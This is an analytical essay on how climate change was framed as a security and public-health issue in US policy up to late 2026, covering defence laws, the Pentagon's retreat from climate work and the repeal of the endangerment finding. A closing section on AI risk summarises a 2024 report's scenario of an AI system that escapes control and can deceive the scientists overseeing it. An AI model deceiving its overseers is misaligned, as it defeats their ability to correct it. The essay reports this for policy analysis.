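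The Biden administration wanted defence contractors to report their greenhouse gas emissions, but both chambers of Congress, including a Senate that Democrats controlled, voted to restrict this. The defence authorisation act for 2024 suspended the requirement for a year. The act for 2025, passed in December 2024, extended the suspension by two years and, as Conger describes, barred the Pentagon from issuing the rule at all. It also funded work with foreign militaries on resilience and expanded a programme that uses military satellites to spot wildfires.

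There were therefore two divisions. The first was between the parties, which were so sharply split by 2023 that a single vote decided the House's position on Biden's orders. The second was between adaptation and mitigation, and Democrats also gave way on that one. Conger credits the focus on missions and bases with keeping the security frame partly out of party politics, and the final laws support his view.

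Biden's expansion of the security frame gave opponents more to attack and made the frame more obviously partisan, but it probably did not create the opposition. Most House Republicans had already voted against the frame in 2017, when it involved little more than a report and a list of vulnerable bases. By 2024, support for the frame was partly divided by party, though less so than support for climate policy in general.

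### Russia's veto

After 14 years of debate at the United Nations, Ireland and Niger proposed that the Security Council make climate-related security risk a central part of the UN's work on preventing conflict. Their text asked mainly for better analysis and a report from the Secretary-General within two years, according to Crisis Group's *How UN Member States Divided Over Climate Security* (2021). It would not have required any country to cut emissions.

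On 13 December 2021, twelve of the Security Council's fifteen members voted for the resolution on climate-related security risk, India and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. Russia's vote was a veto, so the resolution failed. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk* gives each country's reasons. Russia's representative said the proposal would divert attention from the real causes of conflict and belonged in the UN's climate negotiations. India's representative said rich countries were trying to evade their responsibilities in those negotiations and called on them for $1 trillion in climate finance. China's representative warned against the "securitization" of climate issues, the same term scholars use, and complained that the text did not address emission cuts or the duties of developed countries.

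Most of these objections dated from the Council's first debate in 2007, but many governments had changed sides since then. In 2021, 113 countries co-sponsored the draft, the second-highest number for any Council draft. They included 26 of the UN's 54 African members, with strong support in the Sahel, where drought and insurgency occur together. Most of the world's governments now backed the security frame, but the draft failed because the Council's rules allow a single permanent member to veto it.

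Some supporters had doubts too. Kenya voted in favour but did not co-sponsor the text, apparently because it was disappointed with what rich countries had offered at the Glasgow climate summit a month earlier. France had feared that forcing a veto would set the subject back. *Climate change resolution fails to pass UN Security Council* (2022), from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, concluded that Western governments should stop treating climate change as a security issue and look for smaller steps that opponents could accept.

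Some smaller steps had succeeded, since the Council had already recognized climate change as a threat in the Sahel. But a change of vocabulary would not have met India's demand for money.

### What the security frame paid for

Conger (2024), in *How Climate Threats are Addressed in the National Defense Authorization Act*, sorts the climate provisions of seven annual defence laws into a rough sequence. Congress first asked for assessments of the danger and plans to deal with it, then concentrated on making bases more resilient, and later put more money into projects such as local power grids and natural flood barriers. These measures covered most of what the retired officers had requested on defence. The same laws did very little to advance the officers' recommendation that the United States help to stabilize the climate.

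The largest American law on mitigation, the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022, passed separately and without any Republican votes. It provided roughly $370 billion over ten years for energy and climate, mostly as tax credits for clean electricity, electric vehicles and the factories that make them. Democrats promoted it mainly as a way to create jobs and lower energy bills, and its name did not mention the climate. The Pentagon's climate request for 2024 was $5.13 billion, about a seventh of the Act's average annual amount, and most of that request was for withstanding damage.

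Advocates of lower emissions could get a small amount of adaptation with votes from both parties, or a large amount of mitigation with votes from one. Relying on one party was riskier, because a law it passes alone is easier to attack when the other party returns to power.

This does not show that the security frame prevented mitigation. Perhaps no argument could have won Republican votes for a law on that scale. Senator Joseph Lieberman's America's Climate Security Act of 2007 came close to testing this. It used the security frame in its title, set out to cut emissions and had support from both parties, but Brunner notes that it died in the Senate. Putting the word "security" in the title of an emissions bill was apparently not enough to pass it, even when the gap between the parties was narrower than it is now.

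The legal use of "public health" produced some mitigation, while the security frame produced hardly any. The Clean Power Plan never took effect, but the endangerment finding remained in force throughout Trump's first term and continued to support limits on vehicle emissions. The doctors' campaign contributed little to this result.

### Hurricane Michael

Even the hardening of military bases may be due more to storm damage than to the security frame. In October 2018 Hurricane Michael hit Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida with winds of 160 miles per hour, flipped fighter jets and damaged more than 600 buildings. The Air Force spent nearly $5 billion to repair the base and make it more resistant to storms. After a typhoon struck Andersen Air Force Base on Guam in 2023, repairs and upgrades cost nearly $10 billion, according to Floodlight. Each sum is far larger than the Pentagon's request for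 base resilience in either 2023 or 2024.

Congress ordered the list of vulnerable bases in December 2017 and the new planning rules in August 2018, both before Michael. This rules out the simplest version of the sceptical argument, that the storm caused these measures, though earlier storms may have helped. Conger (2018), in *U.S. Congress Addresses Climate Change and Security in the Latest Defense Bill*, described the second law as a result of the consensus reached the year before. The wording of the 2017 clause also suggests that the security frame played a part, since it relied heavily on statements by current and former military and intelligence officials.

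Any government that wanted to keep flying from Tyndall would have rebuilt it after the storm, and its engineers would have asked for stronger roofs even if nobody had called climate change a threat multiplier. The security frame could still have affected how they prepared for future dangers. Engineers who rely on past records build for past storms, but the 2018 law told planners to prepare for "changing environmental conditions", which could mean raising a building to allow for a higher sea in 2060. The $5 billion figure combines repairs with upgrades, so it does not show how much this extra protection cost.

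Spending at bases that have escaped disaster would be better evidence, because storm or flood damage could not explain it. The 2023 request included some spending of this kind, but The Well News' *$3B in DOD Budget to Address Climate Change* reports that much of the money was to repair hurricane and flood damage or to protect bases against future floods and wildfires, without separating the two. The Army's base on Kwajalein, a Pacific atoll, suggests how the process often works. In a 2018 study, the Pentagon found that the rising sea threatened the base's fresh water. In 2024 unusually large waves severely damaged the base, and that December Congress authorized $50 million to repair it.

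## What was removed and what survived in 2025 and 2026

Career analysts and Congress preserved the security frame during Donald Trump's first term, but it has been harder to preserve in his second. One of his first actions was to cancel President Biden's 2021 order on climate change as a national-security concern, according to WFAE's *Among the Trump administration's first Pentagon cuts* (2025). Any president can easily cancel a predecessor's order, but this time his appointees also changed what the analysts published. In February 2026 they rescinded the endangerment finding, which had lasted through his first term.

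### The threat assessments

On 25 March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, presented the Annual Threat Assessment to the Senate. As Sikorsky (2025) pointed out in *2025 Annual Threat Assessment First in Over A Decade*, it was the first in more than a decade to leave out climate change. Angus King, an independent senator from Maine, asked Gabbard whether climate change had been solved and who had decided to omit it. Axios' *Climate change taken off spy agencies' global threat list* reports that she said the assessment concentrated on "the most extreme and critical direct threats" and that she had not told the agencies to avoid the subject.

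A threat multiplier is by definition an indirect threat, and the agencies had said in 2009 that climate change would affect the United States mostly by damaging other countries. The modest wording that sceptical officers could accept in 2007 therefore gave Gabbard a convenient reason to drop the subject. Listing only direct threats would be a reasonable editorial choice, but what she did later in 2025 makes it hard to believe that this was the whole explanation. She gutted the office that covered climate and the environment at the National Intelligence Council, the agencies' centre for long-range analysis, and accused it of pursuing a "political agenda" at odds with the president's priorities.

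The 2026 assessment also left out climate change. According to Sikorsky (2026), in *US Intelligence Community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Ignores Climate Change*, it came closest to the subject in a sentence about extreme weather driving migration, particularly in Central America. It described the Arctic as increasingly accessible without explaining why. In 2019, by contrast, Trump tried to let William Happer, an adviser who rejects mainstream climate science, vet the agencies' climate analysis. The attempt failed, and the agencies' warning that year was blunt. In Trump's first term, custom and directors who respected it seem to have protected the analysts' wording.

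Sikorsky, a former intelligence officer who directs the Center for Climate and Security, expects analysts to conclude from the omissions that climate warnings are unwelcome. This is plausible but hard to check from outside, because the agencies publish little of what they write.

### Hegseth's memo and its exception

Pete Hegseth, Trump's defence secretary, said in March 2025 that his department "does not do climate change crap". In a memo dated 17 March, the Department of Defense (2025) called climate considerations "unrelated to the Department's mission". Hegseth ordered every part of the department to remove references to climate change from its mission statements. He also told officials to revise existing instructions, and barred climate initiatives from the department's multi-year spending plan.

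The same memo made a large exception for assessing and reducing "weather-related" risks and for "improving the resilience of military installations". Days later the Pentagon updated its planning guide for bases. The 2022 version used the word "climate" 54 times and the new one does not use it at all, according to *Hegseth says climate change is 'crap.'*, an April 2026 Bloomberg report in the Miami Herald. The new guide still directs planners to identify and reduce the risks of extreme weather.

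Research had no such exception, and that March the Pentagon cancelled 91 studies on climate and other topics. It said this would save $30 million, which was about 0.6 percent of its climate request for 2024. Scientific American's *Pentagon Starts Purging Climate Change Measures* reports that several examined whether a hotter planet could make African countries less stable. The Pentagon had been paying for research on the link between drought and violence, which critics had for thirty years called the weakest part of the security argument.

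The department also gave up most of its work on emissions. Navy Secretary John Phelan ended his service's Climate Action 2030 programme, according to Axios' *From subs to bases, "climate change crap" has consequences for U.S. military* (2025). The Pentagon deleted from its website the Army's 2022 climate strategy, which had called for all-electric tactical vehicles by 2050. Will Rogers, who advised the secretary of the Army on climate until January 2025, told Bloomberg that funding for hybrid and electric vehicles had declined. The Army is still developing its M1E3 tank, which has a hybrid engine. Hybrids are harder to detect by their heat, so commanders have a reason to want them apart from the climate.

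Some of the blame for these cuts may belong to the Biden administration. Bret Strogen, an Army energy adviser in Trump's first term, told Scientific American that preparing for floods and drought was the Pentagon's business but that "reducing emissions is not the DOD's role". He thought the push to add climate goals to programmes never designed to cut emissions may have made those programmes targets. This probably explains part of what happened, but not why Hegseth also cancelled studies of instability in Africa, which had nothing to do with the military's emissions and were close to what the retired officers had warned about in 2007.

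### Construction continues

At Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida, the Air Force is still rebuilding what Hurricane Michael destroyed in 2018. It has raised the new buildings more than a foot above the ground to keep them dry through 75 years of sea-level rise, and designed their roofs for winds of up to 165 miles per hour. Artificial oyster reefs will break up the waves offshore. Colonel Robert Bartlow, who leads the work, expects it to be 70 percent complete in 2027. He sees no conflict with Hegseth's orders and describes the aim as "preserving lethality". The military is also building a flood wall at the Naval Academy in Maryland and raising a low-lying runway in Virginia.

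These projects are weaker evidence of durability than they look, because the military planned much of the work years ago. Finishing a half-built base does not show that a government would start another. Decisions made since January 2025 are a better test.

The best example is the annual defence policy law for fiscal year 2026, which Congress passed with votes from both parties and Trump signed on 19 December 2025. It strengthens the military's ability to fight wildfires, raises the cost limit for replacing buildings that disasters destroy, and requires commanders to identify the biggest risks to their bases' water supply. Earlier laws dealt with long-term resilience, Arctic strategy and climate risk assessments. The new law is narrower, as Conger observes in *Preparing for Disaster*, and concentrates on wildfires and other disasters that already affect the armed forces.

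Both sides have learned to avoid the word "climate". At a House hearing on 4 March 2026, members questioned Pentagon officials about stormwater, extreme heat and the electric grid. In *Managing Disaster at the US Department of Defense*, Conger calls natural disasters and resilience "proxy topics" and advises advocates, at least for 2026, to talk to the Pentagon about the damage from particular disasters instead of climate change as a whole. This fits Eitel's survey, in which Republicans who had read nothing about climate supported some of the same policies about as much as Independents did.

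The defence law for 2020 required major bases to include climate resilience in their master plans, according to the DoD Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog. A defence secretary's memo cannot repeal that requirement, but many bases had neglected it long before Hegseth took office. In June 2024 the DoD Inspector General (2024) reported that none of four bases it examined had updated its plan. Officials at three of them had not prepared the required climate assessments because they were unfamiliar with the rules.

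The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found similar problems in February 2026. Disasters and extreme weather had done at least $15 billion of damage to military bases in ten years. The Pentagon had not tracked all the costs or fully built climate projections into its designs, and it still had many master plans to update. Conger thinks the true damage is larger, because the department has a maintenance backlog of more than $130 billion and never repairs some storm damage.

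Money may also become scarcer. Rogers estimates that bases receive about 80 percent of what they need for daily operations, and he worries that the Pentagon will use money meant for fortifying them to pay for the war in Iran. Inkstick's *The Pentagon Retreats from Climate Fight as Heat and Storms Slam Troops* reports that Pentagon leaders have abandoned adaptation plans as well as research. It also reports more than 10,000 cases of heat illness among troops since 2018. Raising runways does not protect troops from heat during training, so the claim that adaptation survived is true mainly of buildings.

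### The end of the endangerment finding

On 12 February 2026, EPA administrator Lee Zeldin signed a rule rescinding the health frame's main legal achievement, the 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The finding did not survive under another name. The rule also repealed every greenhouse-gas standard for cars and trucks. It took effect on 20 April, according to Chemnick (2026), *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*.

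When EPA proposed the repeal in August 2025, it argued both that it lacked legal authority and that the science was too uncertain. The scientific argument relied on a report by five outside researchers whom the Department of Energy had recruited. Environmental groups sued over how the department had set up the panel, and on 30 January 2026 a federal court ruled that the department had broken the law on open meetings, public records and balanced membership. Two weeks later EPA issued the final rule without the scientific argument. DLA Piper's *EPA rescinds greenhouse gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) quotes the agency's statement that its action "does not turn on scientific findings". The ruling may have influenced this choice, but EPA also had good strategic reasons for it.

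EPA's central claim is that "air pollution" in section 202(a) of the Clean Air Act means pollution that harms people "through local or regional exposure". Under this reading, exhaust that forms smog over Los Angeles counts, but carbon dioxide does not, because it mixes throughout the atmosphere and harms people only by warming the climate. In 2009, EPA rejected a similar argument from opponents of the finding. The agency also argues that it should have asked whether new American vehicles endanger anyone by themselves, instead of whether they add to a dangerous worldwide total.

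The second argument relies on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency decides a matter of great economic and political importance. EPA says Congress never clearly authorized it to decide the country's response to global warming. The third argument is that regulating vehicle emissions would be futile. EPA calculates that eliminating all greenhouse-gas emissions from every vehicle in the United States would lower the global temperature in 2100 by only about 0.037 degrees Celsius. Jackson Walker's *EPA Rescinds Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding, Repeals All Vehicle GHG Standards* notes that EPA compared this with a variability of 0.14 degrees in measurements from 2016 to 2025.

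That comparison is weak because temperatures vary from year to year, while a permanent reduction remains after the variation averages out. The larger problem is that nearly every source of greenhouse gases is small beside the world total. In 2009, EPA put American vehicles' share at 4 percent. Twenty-five sources of that size would account for all the warming, and regulating any one of them alone could be called pointless. EPA's argument about cost, which it puts at more than $1 trillion, is fairer, but it bears more on how strict the standards should be than on whether the gases are dangerous.

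*Eliminating the Foundation*, an analysis by Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026) for Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program (EELP), adds that futility is itself a scientific conclusion. EPA says its decision does not depend on climate science, but part of it depends on how much warming American cars cause.

### Why the legal argument matters

If EPA had rescinded the finding on scientific grounds, a later administration could have reviewed the evidence and restored it. A court ruling that the Clean Air Act does not cover global warming would be much harder to undo. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, judges no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law but decide for themselves which reading is best. If they adopt EPA's reading, future administrations could not regulate greenhouse gases under the Act, as Harvard EELP explains. Congress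 would have to pass a new law to allow it.

The legal argument also leaves doctors with little to say. Researchers can rebut a claim that heat waves are harmless by counting deaths, but EPA's main argument is that the statute doesn't cover the cause. Since 2009 the evidence of harm has grown and medical groups have become better organized, but the evidence is irrelevant to that argument, so EPA doesn't have to refute it.

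The finding rested on the phrase "public health or welfare", which Congress has not changed. The phrase supported limits on emissions for seventeen years, until the agency that applied it reinterpreted the words around it. A frame written into law is safer than one in a strategy document, but only while officials or judges continue to read the law the same way.

### The lawsuits

Health organizations led the first challenge, filed on 18 February 2026, the day EPA published the rule. The plaintiffs included the American Public Health Association, the American Lung Association, Physicians for Social Responsibility and several environmental groups (Daly, 2026, *Groups sue Trump's EPA over repeal of rule that supported climate protections*). Eighteen young people sued the same day. An electric-vehicle trade group followed, and Massachusetts, 24 other states and territories, the District of Columbia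 and 12 local governments sued in March.

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that upheld the finding in 2012, is hearing the cases together. The young people asked it to suspend the repeal in the meantime, but it refused on 5 October 2026, ruling that they had not met the "stringent" requirements. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA*, the court also refused some challengers' request to pause the case while EPA considered their petitions to reopen the rule. It gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their written arguments. The repeal remains in force, and the court has not ruled on whether it is lawful.

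The challengers have a strong precedent in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, where EPA made much the same argument and lost. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act, that American vehicles make a "meaningful contribution" to their concentrations, and that agencies may gradually "whittle away" at large problems. EPA now says the decision settled only the Act's general definition of an air pollutant, not the meaning of section 202(a). That reading is strained, since the case was about vehicle emissions under section 202(a).

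But DLA Piper considers it possible that the Supreme Court would uphold the repeal and overrule *Massachusetts* in whole or in part. None of the five justices in the 2007 majority still serves, while three of the four dissenters do. The Court could also accept futility, which EPA offered as a separate reason for repealing the vehicle standards, without deciding whether the agency has authority over greenhouse gases. A later EPA could then try to restore the standards with new calculations.

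Many of the challengers are preparing another lawsuit over procedure. They say EPA relied on modelling that it never released for public comment. *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (Chemnick, 2026) reports that they gave formal notice on 12 June 2026, which started a 180-day period that ends on 9 December.

The administration's position has also created a problem for its own lawyers. Boulder, Colorado, is suing oil companies for billions of dollars in climate damages, and the Supreme Court scheduled argument in that case for 5 October. The Justice Department supports the companies, and its brief said such suits would "supplant EPA as the primary domestic regulator" of these emissions, while EPA was denying that it had any power to regulate them. In August Chemnick (2026), in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback*, suggested that EPA might be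 delaying its repeal of carbon limits for power plants until after the argument. But in September, before the argument, EPA rescinded most of those limits and proposed to declare that it lacks authority there too, according to Harvard EELP's *clean energy*. If the courts agree with EPA, states and cities may have a better claim to act in its place, an outcome the oil companies oppose.

### Soot

An ordinary health rule did better in the same court. In 2024 Biden's EPA tightened the national standard for fine particles, or soot. Industry groups and Republican-led states sued, arguing that EPA lacked the power to do so and had wrongly considered the burden on minority communities. Trump's EPA then asked the judges to throw the standard out. On 26 June 2026 the D.C. Circuit rejected the challengers' arguments and EPA's request, leaving the standard in place (King 2026, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump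 bid to revoke Biden soot rule*).

Soot does much of its harm close to where it was emitted, and the Clean Air Act requires EPA to limit it under a separate programme. EPA's new theory about local and regional exposure does not remove that duty. The agency has said it intends to replace the soot standard, but it would have to write a new rule and defend it.

The soot standard can preserve some of the health benefits that EPA had claimed for its power-plant rule, but it does not limit carbon dioxide. The surviving protections for military bases do not limit greenhouse gas emissions either.

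Even a direct link to health did not always protect a rule. On 20 February 2026, two days after publishing the endangerment repeal, EPA (2026) announced that it had repealed the previous administration's 2024 amendments on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants. Nobody disputes that mercury is poisonous, but the administration was cutting many rules on coal and included these amendments.

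The government has also weakened the research that a future finding would need. In April 2025 it dismissed the researchers who were compiling its flagship climate report, as Axios reported. EPA had relied on such federal assessments in 2009. If a later administration wanted to restore the finding and won the legal right to do so, it would first need to rebuild some of that work.

### Outside the United States

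Governments elsewhere still treat climate change as a security issue, and some have started doing their own analysis. Germany has published an intelligence assessment of climate risk. Britain released a report on nature, biodiversity and security in early 2026, and Australia has carried out an assessment but kept it secret. Sikorsky, who lists all three, hopes more countries will follow, since many had relied on American work.

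These reports show that a change of party in Washington does not end the use of the frame everywhere. They show less about what the frame achieves, because an assessment is only the first step in the sequence that Congress followed from 2017, and a secret assessment cannot influence the public. The British report is also mainly about the loss of nature, which is related to climate change but distinct from it.

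### A new name or a smaller policy?

Conger and several former officials are optimistic about the Pentagon's record because they see the military as practical and expect it to protect its bases whatever the threat is called. Conger gave Bloomberg the example of a flooded road that cuts off a base. If they are right, the security frame survived as "resilience" and "readiness", and only the vocabulary was removed.

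The record fits a harsher view better, because the Pentagon kept its flood walls but dropped most of its effort to cut emissions. In Congress, too, the measures that drew votes from both parties in 2025 offered help with fires and storms. In 2007 the retired officers had asked the country to help stabilize the climate as well as protect its bases, but nothing that continues under the new names helps stabilize the climate. Mitigation had always been the smaller part of the Pentagon's programme, so the security framing had never won firm support for it.

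The government also cut some adaptation work, mainly planning for future conditions. An engineer told to prepare for extreme weather can look up the worst storm on record, but preparing for climate change requires asking how much worse the next one will be. The new planning guide may still allow engineers to plan for worse storms, as Tyndall's builders did. But the Pentagon has cancelled research, the intelligence agencies have lost analysts, and Congress has shifted its focus from long-term risks to present damage. Sherri Goodman told Bloomberg that because climate is "a dirty word", the government is not investing in the ability to predict such dangers.

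The security frame also has fewer visible Republican defenders than in 2017, when 46 House Republicans voted to keep a clause calling climate change a direct threat. *Warren, Lawmakers to Hegseth* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025) shows that the four members of the Senate Armed Services Committee who wrote to Hegseth in March 2025 to protest his cuts were all Democrats. One letter is weak evidence, and Republicans did vote for the disaster clauses that December. They apparently found the projects easier to support than the reason advocates had given for them.

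The health frame had no such fallback. A base commander can describe a sea wall without mentioning climate change, but EPA could limit carbon dioxide only by finding that greenhouse gases endanger people. The table shows how each frame stood in early December 2026.

| | Security: removed or weakened | Security: survived | Health: removed or weakened | Health: survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Climate change in the threat assessments, Pentagon mission statements and base-planning guide | "Resilience", "readiness" and "extreme weather" | The 2009 endangerment finding | "Public health or welfare" in the Clean Air Act, now read more narrowly |
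| Offices | The intelligence office covering climate; the Navy's climate programme | The engineers and planners who maintain bases | EPA's role in limiting greenhouse gases from vehicles and most of its role for power plants | EPA's duty to limit soot |
| Budgets | 91 studies on climate and other topics; much of the work on emissions | Rebuilding at Tyndall; flood walls and raised runways | Work on the government's flagship climate report | Little federal money was at stake in the rules, since industry paid to comply |
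| Laws and rules | New defence law narrowed to fires, disasters and water | Earlier duties to plan for resilience, often poorly followed | All greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles and most for power plants, with lawsuits pending | The 2024 soot standard, upheld in June 2026 |

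## How AI risk became a national-security issue, 2023 to 2026

The March 2026 threat assessment, which left out climate change, had a separate chapter on artificial intelligence. In 2023, the best-known warnings about advanced AI came from researchers and company executives, who mostly described a danger to humanity. Governments that took up these warnings focused more on the danger to the nation, and some of the remedies changed as a result.

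### Security language before 2025

Journalists were describing AI as a competition long before the campaign about AI risk began. For *Contending Frames*, a Georgetown University study, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million American news articles from 2012 to 2020 for four ways of presenting AI: as a competition, a source of "killer robots", an economic gold rush and the end of work. They found the competition frame 1,702 times, more than twice as often as any other. Campaigners used the killer-robots frame to argue for a ban on autonomous weapons. It was almost as common as the competition frame in 2015, but was the rarest of the four by 2020.

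These counts overstate how often articles described rivalry between countries, because the search also picked up competition between companies. Of the 1,702 cases, 380 came from PR Newswire, which distributes press releases. More than 95 percent of the articles on AI used none of the four frames. Still, people who began calling AI a security issue in 2023 were addressing an audience that had often heard about an AI race.

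In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That summer Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a Senate committee that AI could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026. His testimony was frame bridging, because it linked AI to biological weapons, which senators already worried about. In October President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government.

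Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that Biden's order focused mostly on risks and prevention, not on threats and adversaries. When they labelled its passages by theme, the most common labels were "risk" (42 percent) and "regulation" (20 percent). Across all 25 texts in their study, they used the label "militarization" 575 times and "regulation" 457 times. These texts rarely discussed adversaries and regulation together. The label "adversary" coincided with "regulation" only once, compared with 18 times for "militarization".

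Speakers' institutions seemed to influence the language they chose. A 2024 State Department text used neither kind of language and treated AI as an ordinary policy subject. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that risk language leads to more lasting and cooperative policy. They may be right, but a study of what people wrote cannot show which policies lasted.

Some safety researchers used the language of emergencies to ask for prevention. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined three threats to US national security: an AI system that escapes human control, a foreign power that steals a powerful model, and users who get around a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. In the loss-of-control scenario, a company's new model speeds up AI research tenfold. Tests suggest it will soon be able to deceive the scientists overseeing it, but the company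 puts it to work anyway because it fears a less careful competitor will get ahead. Officials know about the danger but focus more on misuse and competition with China.

Wasil and colleagues recommended regular government interviews with employees of AI companies, a hotline for warnings, emergency drills, and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. Most of these measures would help against all three threats, so an official worried only about Chinese spies could support them.

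Meanwhile, the US government pursued speed as well as caution. From October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, which slows a rival but not American companies. In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum that told agencies to test frontier models for dangerous abilities and told the armed forces and intelligence services to adopt AI faster.

### Two institutes change their names

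Britain and the United States both announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park in England. The institutes' main task was to test frontier models. The political mood changed in early 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI and Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Days later Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

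| | AI Security Institute (Britain) | CAISI (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Testing models for help with weapons and cyberattacks; research on loss of control | Voluntary testing agreements with companies; tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers |
| Dropped | Bias and freedom of speech as subjects | "Safety" as its stated purpose |
| Gained | A team on criminal misuse, shared with the Home Office; closer work with defence scientists | Assessing foreign AI systems, including for hidden "backdoors"; opposing foreign rules that burden American companies |

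Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change, and this was mostly true of its work on catastrophic risks. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend. A Conservative government had created the institute and a Labour government renamed it, so its core work had survived a change of party. The change was worse for people who had wanted the government to study unfair treatment by algorithms.

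The American change went further. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but he kept the security tests. His department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. This wording favours testing for misuse over testing for loss of control, because a tester can show that a model helps a novice with a dangerous experiment, while loss of control in its most serious form is much harder to demonstrate before it happens.

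CAISI also took part in the competition with China. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, less capable and less secure than American ones. Such tests are useful to anyone choosing a model, but this was a mild case of redirection, because Biden's officials had set up the body to check whether American companies' models were safe, and it was now also showing that those companies were ahead.

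### AI in the 2026 threat assessment

In 2025 US intelligence agencies raised AI largely as part of the threat from China. Dawn's *China poses top military cyber threat to US* reports that they expected the Chinese military to use language models to create fake news, imitate people and support attacks on networks. They also said China planned to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030.

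A year later, AI had its own heading, beside quantum computing, in the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) reported that AI had become a major theme, that the agencies increasingly described it in strategic terms, and that they had left out disinformation.

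The AI chapter is only about a page long. In it, the agencies wrote that humans must keep control of "the machines" and that engineers should reduce the risks of AI autonomy in military and intelligence systems before those systems are widely used. They did not explain how humans might lose control. Much of the chapter concerns the advantage of being first, the supply of advanced chips, and China, which they called the most capable competitor. The chapter uses both threat and risk language, but the passages about an adversary are longer and more specific.

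The 2026 edition, like the one before it, was supposed to cover only the most direct threats, which had been Tulsi Gabbard's reason for leaving out climate change. It included AI even though the agencies described AI partly as an opportunity for the United States. This suggests that AI was easier to include because the administration wanted to lead in it, while it preferred not to discuss climate change.

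Trump later gave the intelligence director a formal role in AI policy. On 4 October 2026 he chose Jay Clayton, who by then held Gabbard's former post, to lead a task force he called the "Super Intelligence Force". According to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026), its job is to coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World". Its other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Trump did not ask for binding safety rules. A few days earlier, he had announced that AI executives had signed a voluntary accord, which in effect left the companies to police themselves.

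### Restraint or speed

A defence ministry that accepts the climate threat may do nothing about emissions, but it has no military reason to want more warming. AI is different because it can be used as a weapon and states compete to have it. A model that finds flaws in software can help someone attack a power grid or help engineers repair it, and an agency that fears China having such a model will probably want a better one of its own. Deudney's 1990 objection that security language directs attention to foreign enemies is therefore a bigger problem for AI than it was for climate.

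The same premises can support opposite policies. Suppose, using invented figures, that slowing down would cut the chance of a catastrophic AI accident from 10 to 5 percent but raise the chance that China takes the lead from 20 to 40 percent. Slowing down removes 5 percentage points of one risk and adds 20 of the other, so it is worth doing only if the accident would be more than four times as bad as losing the lead. Someone who thinks the accident could kill everyone will easily accept that it would be. An official who doubts that such an accident can happen, or who thinks Chinese dominance would be nearly as bad, will want to go faster.

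If an agreement with China led both countries to slow down, the chance of China taking the lead might stay near 20 percent, and restraint would have a much smaller downside. But such an agreement requires some trust in a country that people making the security argument present as the enemy.

The American public seems to feel both pressures. In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that respondents still split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce the risk. Many, particularly Trump's voters, prioritized staying ahead of other countries.

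The Politico poll result resembles the climate experiment by McCright and colleagues, in which a security article convinced readers that emissions mattered for national security without noticeably raising their support for cutting them. Many people in the poll likewise accepted that AI was dangerous but didn't support slowing down. More alarming messages may therefore do little for advocates of a slowdown, who would probably gain more by showing that the country could slow down without losing to China. Politico's question tied slowing down to the possibility of falling behind, so people might answer differently if asked about every country slowing down together.

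### Do security arguments lower safety standards?

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an AI race has already made military systems less safe. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They focus on risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which someone has to act.

Khlaaf and West take their example from nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, later helped found the formal study of technological risk. He proposed that the risk from nuclear power should not exceed the everyday risks people already accept, which he put at about 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr thought engineers should estimate the risks and public institutions should decide how much risk was acceptable. Khlaaf and West say the United States largely followed this division of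 labour, even during an arms race with the Soviet Union.

AI has no agreed threshold of this kind. According to Khlaaf and West, AI companies and safety organizations have set their own, citing a race with China and speculative dangers to humanity as reasons to put AI into military systems quickly. They also accuse these groups of using engineering terms in ways that make them meaningless. For instance, a "safety case" is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, but a general-purpose chatbot has no single use to test it against.

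They argue that this weakens the military. Unreliable models could cause mistakes in battle, and an enemy could exploit their flaws. A country that lowers its standards to stay ahead of China may therefore give China an advantage, which is the "self-fulfilling prophecy" in the paper's subtitle.

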